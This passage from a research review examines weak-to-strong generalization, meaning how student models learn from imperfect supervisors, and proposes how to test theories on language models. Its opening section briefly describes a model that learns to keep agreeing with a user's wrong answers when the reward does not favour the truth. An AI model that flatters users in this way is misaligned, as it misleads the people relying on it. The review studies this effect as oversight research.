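The reward formula explains much of the contrast. If s is spread evenly over its range, accepting a wrong sum earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model without labels has no incentive to stop agreeing with the user. With correct labels, a model can learn that rejecting a wrong sum earns more reward whenever s is below 1, which is about half the time. At test time it only has to extend that pattern to lower values of s. The experiment shows that a description of the supervisor can make flawed feedback usable when some of that feedback favours the truth. This is easier than recovering the truth from feedback that never favours it.

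In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a model on politically slanted articles. Labelling the slant during training and asking for an unbiased article afterwards raised even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 percent, but the model had scored 82.0 percent before fine-tuning. They planted the slant but not the concept being measured, because another language model judged what counted as even-handed.

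### Simulated experts

A student can also learn from many supervisors at once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. Nobody knows exactly which mistakes real players share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used simulated experts with planted knowledge and mistakes.

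Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real knowledge base and gave every person, country and other entity a fictional name. Each expert had a personal copy of the facts, some of them wrong, and wrote short paragraphs from it. The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models on these paragraphs and asked them to complete the true facts.

In the first setting, the experts made mistakes independently. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts, a GPT-2 model trained on their writing got more than 80 percent right. Only about 20 of the experts give the correct answer to a typical question, but the other 80 answers are spread over many wrong entities, so the correct answer is usually the most common. This can't happen in a task with only two possible answers, because all the wrong answers are the same.

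The model has to choose its most probable answer each time. When it instead sampled answers in proportion to their predicted probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

This gain is relative to one expert. Taking the experts' most common answer would also do far better than one expert, so the result doesn't show that the model corrects mistakes on which its sources agree. Each expert also repeats its own mistakes, so a model trained on a single expert should learn them.

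In the second setting, the experts specialise. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied α, which sets how strongly the experts keep to clusters they know. An expert who is right about a cluster with probability s writes down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). Even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts and a high enough α.

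Suppose one expert in 100 knows a fact and the other 99 would get it wrong. When α is 1, only the expert who knows the fact writes about it. When α is 0.8, each of the others also writes about it with probability 0.2, which produces about 20 wrong statements for every right one. The right answer can then be the most common only if the wrong answers differ from each other.

For two experts, they prove that the model can outperform both only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to write about it. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that the model outperforms them. The condition applies to a model that reproduces the mixture of the experts' answers instead of picking the most common one.

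In the third setting, no single expert knows the answer, but two experts together do. If one knows who a person's employer is and another knows where that employer is based, the model should be able to combine the facts. The experts make no errors, so the setting tests whether the model can combine knowledge, not whether it can correct mistakes. After training on 80,000 worked combinations, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. More varied phrasing raised this to 37 percent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60 percent, although the task then becomes recalling two separate facts.

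### Transformers trained from scratch

Fictional names prevent a pretrained model from using facts it has already learned, but the model still retains the concept of a country and the structure of sentences. Training from random weights can remove this prior knowledge too. Krestnikov trained models this way on one right and one wrong solution to each of 5,000 maths problems.

The measurement mattered as much as the training. Researchers often check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Suppose a problem has four possible wrong solutions. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data gives the correct solution 50 percent and each wrong one 12.5 percent. It passes this check every time without any preference for the truth. Krestnikov instead compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together, so that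 such a model scores exactly 50 percent.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise test (%) | Random errors: all wrong solutions (%) | One consistent false rule: all wrong solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

On the stricter measure, only the largest model prefers the correct solutions, and its margin is 9 points instead of 37. The smallest models score very low because they spread probability over solutions that never appeared in the data, not because they prefer errors. The smallest one did this even when a similar dataset contained no false rule. The scores just below 50 in the last column are mainly due to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

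A further experiment used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. It kept the same possible wrong solutions and changed only how they were chosen. When the model could learn which wrong solution went with which problem, the correct solution's share fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong solution in the data. Errors that look alike individually can therefore affect the student differently, depending on whether it can predict which one comes next.

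These models have no pre-training, but their results don't refute Yao and colleagues' claim that language models need pre-training to outperform their supervisors, because each model saw the correct solution to every problem and the main scores come from those same problems.

A student trained from scratch may fail to recover a planted concept. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) planted logical functions of bit strings and flipped some input bits at random. For some functions, the best prediction from the corrupted inputs follows a simpler rule than the true function, and transformers learned the simpler rule. The noise is in the inputs rather than the labels, but the result shows that a preference for simple rules doesn't always favour the truth.

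### What the experimenter no longer controls

In Charikar and colleagues' testbed, the experimenter controls how well the student's features suit the concept. With a pretrained model, pre-training determines the features, so the experimenter can measure some of their properties but can't set them.

How much experimenters can measure depends on how much of the model is trainable. Liu and colleagues train only the final classifier in their image experiments, so the set of predictors available to the student is known, and true labels can show how well the best of them does. But changing the features in this design requires switching to another vision model, which also changes the architecture and the pre-training data. The theory predicts larger gains when the two models' features overlap less. The experimenters could vary this overlap by itself in the regression simulations, but comparing real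 pairs of models would vary many things at once.

When fine-tuning changes all the weights, even the set of available predictors is hard to describe. Li and Cai's split between transmitted and filtered error then applies only to the extent that a linear approximation describes the fine-tuning.

A separate problem is that the student may already know the concept. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pretrained models to label their own training data by searching for a set of labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on true labels for judging maths solutions and common misconceptions. On such tasks, a student may beat its supervisor because the pseudolabels only indicate which familiar concept to apply. The results of an experiment with planted errors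 could then depend more on how well the student already knew the task than on the errors.

### Invented concepts and probes

An invented concept reduces this problem. To check their own method, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the word "sun" and asked a 70-billion-parameter model which of two poems was better. Without labels, the model did no better than chance, because nothing in its pre-training connects good poems with the sun. A student trained by a weak supervisor could therefore learn this preference only from the pseudolabels.

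But the student's features may already represent an invented concept. A language model can certainly detect the word "sun", so a few labels might be enough to teach it the rule. Inventing the rule removes the model's tendency to apply this concept to the task, but not its ability to represent it. An invented rule could also be much simpler than the natural concept it replaces. The experimenter could train the student on increasing numbers of true labels to measure how quickly it learns each concept, then choose an invented concept that is about as hard to learn as the natural one.

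Probes can test directly whether a concept is present in the features before the student sees any pseudolabels. They need a baseline, because Mallen and colleagues found that even probes with random weights, once oriented correctly, fairly often distinguish true from false statements. A poor result is also hard to interpret, since a linear probe can miss a concept that the model represents nonlinearly.

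A probe may also find the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a cue to one of the two at random, so that the cue carried no information about which was correct. The cue was extra punctuation, a change of tense or a character who agreed with the solution. It still misled several methods that use no labels or only labels for easier tasks. The character's agreement misled them most and the change of tense least.

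They also used real political statements that differ in accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning, even with a prompt about accuracy. None of the methods they tested, including combinations of several probes, was reliable.

Canavan and colleagues had only partial control over the cue in the maths problems. They could set its correlation with the truth to zero, but they had to run the experiment to learn how prominent it was in the model's features. Because they knew where they had put the cue, they could tell when a method had followed it. With natural data, a probe that tracks an unknown cue can look just like one that tracks the truth, as long as the two agree on the examples available for checking.

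## How far testbed results carry over to pretrained language models

Pretrained language models have no planted concepts, so researchers can't check a theory's assumptions directly, but they can still check its predictions. Sometimes only the shape of a curve carries over from the testbed, such as a rise followed by a fall. A harder test is whether a measure taken from the theory ranks many conditions correctly, for example whether researchers can use it to identify which of 28 supervisors will produce the best student. The hardest test is a numerical prediction made before training any models.

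In a toy example from Xue and colleagues, if the true signal makes up 60 percent of the variance of the supervisor's main feature, the predicted squared error is about 0.4 for the supervisor and about 0.16 for the student. A student error of 0.35 would still improve on the supervisor's, but it would refute this prediction.

### Students from different stages of pre-training

In the testbed with a single planted direction, students succeeded only from a good starting point. Yao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. Their students were checkpoints saved at different points in pre-training, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and their supervisors were models with about 1 billion parameters from the same two families. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses is better, with one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each student made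 one pass through 4,000 pseudolabelled examples, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

The earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. Accuracy then rose above the supervisors' and levelled off, though it kept fluctuating. Both models showed a similar pattern on both datasets, so the shape of the accuracy curve from the testbed carries over.

This shape is fairly easy to get right, though. For Pythia, the failures came in roughly the first 15 checkpoints, which cover only about 3 percent of pre-training because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. A model at that stage has few useful features, so almost any theory of weak-to-strong generalization would predict that it fails.

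The plots compare students only with their supervisors, so they also don't show why the early students fail. A barely trained model might do just as badly with true labels, and Yao and colleagues' theory implies that it would. Plotting the strong ceiling at each checkpoint would show whether pre-training helps students overcome the supervisor's mistakes or just helps them learn the task.

Yao and colleagues also trained a linear probe on true labels at each checkpoint and compared its accuracy with the student's over the first 50 checkpoints. This comparison is evidence about how well probe accuracy ranks checkpoints by the students they make. For comparison, they tested how well the model's ordinary evaluation loss predicts student accuracy. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. The rank correlations for loss have their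 sign reversed because a lower loss is better.

| Student and dataset | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues' claim that the probe is substantially more predictive than the loss holds for Pythia, but the results for OLMo are mixed. There, the loss is slightly ahead on R² for helpfulness and clearly ahead on rank correlation for harmlessness.

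The highest R², 0.90, corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.95, but the rank correlation for the same data is only 0.76. We would expect this gap if much of the fit came from the difference between barely trained checkpoints and the rest. In that case, the probe would be good at identifying students that perform very poorly but worse at ranking the others.

The paper also leaves unclear how much the probe and the student differ. Its main text describes the student as a linear classifier on a frozen model, but its appendix describes fine-tuning. If the model was frozen, the student and the probe are nearly the same classifier, with the student trained on pseudolabels and the probe on true labels. The correlation would then show little except that features which work well with true labels also work well with weak ones.

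### When more supervisor-labelled data hurts

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a supervisor model's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. A student larger than its supervisor could reach a lower loss than the supervisor on real text, but only with a limited amount of data. In runs with 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, the student's loss eventually rose again and approached the supervisor's.

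Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that this matches the upper end of the winning range in their regression model. The match is only qualitative, because their formula puts the end of the range at one pseudolabel per weight, and it isn't clear what that would mean for a language model that receives a whole probability distribution with every token.

More than one mechanism could also produce this shape. Zeinalpour and Najafi's student trains to convergence, so the number of pseudolabels has an effect separate from training time. In language-model training, more data usually also means more training steps, and theories based on early stopping predict the same rise and fall. Busbridge and colleagues explain the end of the curve this way: a larger student can represent the supervisor's function and will match it after seeing enough of its outputs. They say that this doesn't explain why the student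 outperforms the supervisor in the middle of the curve. Training students to convergence on text collections of different sizes would help separate the effect of the amount of data from that of training time.

These students also show that a language model can outperform its supervisor without pre-training. They started from random weights and learned only from the supervisor's outputs, yet some of them beat the supervisor. However, they saw billions of tokens, each with a full set of probabilities, whereas students in the checkpoint study saw only 4,000 labels. It is still plausible that a student needs pre-training to beat its supervisor with a few thousand labels.

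Busbridge and colleagues also started with language models. In their distillation runs, a better supervisor sometimes produced a worse student, and they then reproduced this effect in kernel regression and in a small synthetic network. The agreement is again qualitative. It shows that the effect doesn't require anything peculiar to language, but the researchers already knew about the effect when they built the testbeds.

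### Overlap density in real datasets

Shin and colleagues tested overlap density on 19 language datasets. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a linear classifier on the features of Llama 3 8B. They also used nine datasets from a benchmark where the supervisor combines several imperfect sources of labels. For these, the student was a small neural network. In both cases, they sorted the examples with their overlap detector and built training sets with estimated overlap ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

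Student accuracy generally rose with the estimated overlap, as it did in the synthetic mixture. The same three regimes also appeared. Depending on the dataset, the student was worse than the supervisor, about equal to it, or close to the strong ceiling.

But these regimes cover almost every possible result. Shin and colleagues attribute the worst one to too few overlap examples or a noisy detector, so a dataset on which overlap doesn't help doesn't necessarily count against the theory. They could make the test stricter by measuring the detector's accuracy on planted data and using that accuracy to predict each dataset's regime before training the student.

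The rise may have another cause. The detector classifies the examples with the lowest supervisor confidence as hard-only, so raising the estimated overlap tends to remove doubtful pseudolabels. That might help any student, whether or not the remaining examples contain hard features. Confidence alone had a small effect in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026). Training students on the supervisor's most confident answers instead of random ones raised average accuracy from 74.7 to 75.1 percent for OLMo2-13B and lowered it from 86.0 to 85.7 percent for Qwen3-14B. But that paper used different tasks and models, so a comparison at equal pseudolabel accuracy would be more convincing.

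Shin and colleagues also tried a simple ranking task. They split real datasets into two sources with estimated overlap densities of 0.9 and 0.1 and let an algorithm choose where to collect data over 25 rounds. On the two datasets they highlight, students trained on the data it chose were more accurate than students trained on data from randomly chosen sources. The same detector created the sources and guided the choice between them, so the algorithm could be expected to find the denser source. The students' improvement is more informative. Ranking two sources correctly is still weak evidence, because a random guess would be right half the time.

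### Ranking supervisors without labels

The best evidence for agreement in ranking comes from Xue and colleagues. Their measure compares the labelling patterns that two models can express on the same unlabelled examples, using only each model's principal features. It is large if the student can express some pattern that the supervisor can't. Errors of that kind are the ones that hold the student back, so a larger value should mean a worse student. They kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor in three settings:

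| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Trained part of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a chemistry model | 150 small transformers | three molecular properties | final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | two sets of ethical judgements | final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | all weights |

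The measure had a strong rank correlation with the student's error in every setting and predicted it better than model size did. Some small chemistry models produced better students than larger ones did, probably because the small ones had trained for longer. Among the language-model supervisors with smaller internal representations, the dimension of those representations was a poor predictor of the student's error, but the measure still ranked the supervisors well.

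The Qwen-7B result is the most surprising, because the theory assumes fixed features and fine-tuning changes them. It also required the most judgement. Xue and colleagues represented each model by its activations across layers, after finding that features from the last layer gave worse results, and they had to choose a cut-off for the principal features and an effective strength of regularization. Choosing settings after seeing the results makes a good correlation easier to find. A stricter test would choose them on one set of tasks and keep them fixed for the others.

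Another concern is that the measure predicts the student's error rather than its gain. A supervisor with richer features will usually be more accurate, and more accurate supervisors tend to produce better students. The measure could therefore predict well just by ranking supervisors by accuracy. The comparisons with size and dimension don't rule this out, but comparing supervisors with equal accuracy and different features would.

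In their distillation experiments, Busbridge and colleagues found that a supervisor's size and amount of training data affected the student only through the supervisor's own loss. This is compatible with Li and Cai's argument that accuracy doesn't determine a supervisor's value. The supervisors in these experiments had the same basic design and learned from the same corpus, so students probably inherited a similar share of each one's error. When that share is similar, accuracy is a good guide to a supervisor's value. The experiments can't show what happens with more varied supervisors.

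### Predicting a number

None of these studies uses a testbed to predict the size of a language model's gain. The closest is Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law, which predicts the student's loss from its size, its data and the supervisor's loss. Its predictions were accurate to about 1 percent, even when the researchers fitted it to weaker models and applied it to stronger ones. But they estimated its coefficients from language-model runs, not from a testbed.

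The law also can't predict weak-to-strong gains, because the formula as printed sets the student's loss to the supervisor's loss plus a positive term. The formula can still fit well overall, since a 1 percent error in a loss of 2.3 is 0.023, which can be larger than a small gain. A law can therefore predict each model's performance accurately and still be wrong about the difference between two models.

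Xue and colleagues' theorem could be tested numerically because, with true labels, it gives an estimate of the average squared difference between the predictions of the student and the strong ceiling, not just a ranking. The molecular tasks would suit this test because they involve regression on frozen features, as in the theory. The label-free measure gives only an upper bound, which is useful in practice but harder to refute.

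### Objections to testbeds

Data drawn from a theorem's own model can test the algebra and the constants, but not whether the model is plausible. For example, Zeinalpour and Najafi's simulations draw inputs whose variances follow a power law. Even a close match between the results and the formula can't show that a language model's features have such variances.

Experimenters can answer the charge that testbeds are circular by breaking assumptions on purpose. If a prediction still holds, the assumption was probably needed only for the proof. If it fails, they know to check that assumption in real models. Oh and colleagues' three outcomes appeared in an experiment far outside their theorems' conditions, while Charikar and colleagues' misfit measured a loss instead of a gain once the student had the worse features. Experimenters can also run negative controls, which show that the theory can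 predict when there will be no gain. These are good answers, but only measurements on language models can show which conditions those models meet.

Another objection is that fine-tuning all the weights violates an assumption of Li and Cai's analysis. The analysis assumes that the student is linear in its labels, so training on the average of two supervisors' labels gives the average of the two students they would produce separately. Choosing new hyperparameters, such as the stopping time, for each set of labels also violates this assumption, even with frozen features.

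Freezing the representations removes part of the problem. Shin and colleagues did this in their language experiments, and Xue and colleagues did it in two of their settings, so only the final predictor changed. Shin and colleagues justify this choice by citing Burns and colleagues, who found that linear probing and full fine-tuning often give similar results. Xue and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often behaves like training a linear model on features derived from the model's gradients. Their ranking also held up when they trained all of Qwen-7B.

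This makes a linear approximation reasonable for ranking supervisors, but not necessarily for predicting the size of a gain. To test the approximation directly, one could fine-tune three copies of the student, the first on one supervisor's labels, the second on another's, and the third on the average of the two sets of labels. The difference between the third copy's predictions and the average of the other two copies' predictions would measure the departure from linearity.

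Real supervisors and students also learn from similar data, so they are likely to share mistakes. Goel and colleagues found correlations suggesting that shared mistakes reduce the student's improvement. A testbed that gives the two models unrelated errors may therefore overstate that improvement.

However, a student can still outperform a supervisor that learned from the same data. The Pythia models all learned from the same texts in the same order, and the 6.9-billion-parameter students still came to outperform their 1-billion-parameter supervisor. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the two models learned from different parts of one corpus. Testbeds can also produce related errors, since experimenters can train both models on the same limited set of tasks, as Charikar and colleagues did. But testbeds lack a realistic target for how much the errors should overlap. Experimenters could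 test how much the overlap matters by swapping the supervisors in the checkpoint study, so that Pythia-1B supervises OLMo and OLMo-1B supervises Pythia, while keeping the supervisors' accuracy equal.

Finally, the students in these experiments have at most about 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest current models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' results show that extending trends from smaller models to larger ones is risky. They trained students from two model families on multiple-choice questions, using the smallest model in each family as the supervisor. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five datasets.

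| Student | Before training | With weak labels | With true labels | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 91% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 12% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 87% |

Weak labels became much less useful as the student grew in the OLMo2 family, but not in the Qwen3 family. A prediction about either family based only on the other would have been badly wrong.

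The largest OLMo2 student was capable of learning more. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a small network to judge from the supervisor's internal features whether each answer was right, using true labels from a different dataset. They then used this network to select pseudolabels for training the student. With the selected labels, the same student reached 80.9 percent, almost as high as with true labels, so the quality of the pseudolabels was evidently a large part of the problem.

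The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. The last column measures improvement from the student's own starting point, while Burns and colleagues' performance gap recovered starts from the supervisor's accuracy, which was 43.1 percent for the OLMo2 supervisor. On that measure, OLMo2-13B recovers 83 percent of the gap rather than 12 percent, because it was already 31 points better than its supervisor before training. In Charikar and colleagues' testbed, the student's final predictor begins with no knowledge of the task, so this ambiguity hardly arises. With pretrained models, researchers have to say which improvement their theory is supposed to predict.

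Researchers can therefore only partly answer the size objection with today's experiments. They can treat size as one more condition, make a prediction on small models and test it on larger ones. If the prediction also holds across model families, it is less likely to depend on a trend specific to one family.

### A convincing transfer test

A good test would use one quantity from a testbed to make a prediction about pretrained language models that could prove false. Li and Cai's split between transmitted and filtered error is a suitable candidate because it predicts the sign and size of the gain.

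1. **Fix the method.** Researchers choose which layers of the student to use as its representation and how to estimate the two parts of the error. They can adjust these choices on a few development models and tasks, but not afterwards.

2. **Choose an unfamiliar task with known answers.** An invented rule would do. They measure the student's accuracy before training, to confirm that it doesn't already know the task, and its strong ceiling.

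3. **Construct pseudolabels that are equally accurate but should have different effects.** Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and every set is wrong on 20 percent of examples, which gives a squared error of 0.8. Suppose also that the part of the concept outside the student's representation contributes an error of 0.2. If 0.15 of the supervisor's error is transmitted and 0.65 is filtered out, the predicted gain is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. If 0.7 is transmitted and 0.1 is filtered out, the prediction is a loss of 0.1. Supervisor accuracy can't distinguish the two sets.

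4. **Publish the predictions before training.** They should include several losses as well as gains. If the theory predicts the sign in ten independent conditions, random guessing would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. The researchers should also record what simpler measures predict, such as the supervisor's accuracy, the student's size and its evaluation loss.

5. **Fine-tune all the student's weights.** With frozen features, squared error and plenty of data, the predicted gain follows from algebra, so success would prove little. Full fine-tuning tests whether the linear description is still useful when its main assumption fails. The researchers need several random seeds and a stopping rule that doesn't use true labels.

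6. **Score the signs, the ranking and the sizes separately.** A theory might order the conditions correctly and still predict gains that are twice too large. The test set must also be big enough. With 4,000 examples, as in the checkpoint study, an accuracy of about 70 percent has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a predicted difference of half a point would be hard to detect.

7. **Repeat the test on another model family and a larger student without refitting anything.** The contrast between OLMo2 and Qwen3 makes this step essential.

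8. **Replace the constructed errors with those of real supervisors.** The researchers still know the true labels, so they can calculate the transmitted error and make new predictions. They should include supervisors that share training data with the student and supervisors that don't, matched for accuracy. If the theory works for constructed errors but fails here, the way real models make mistakes is the first place to look for the reason.
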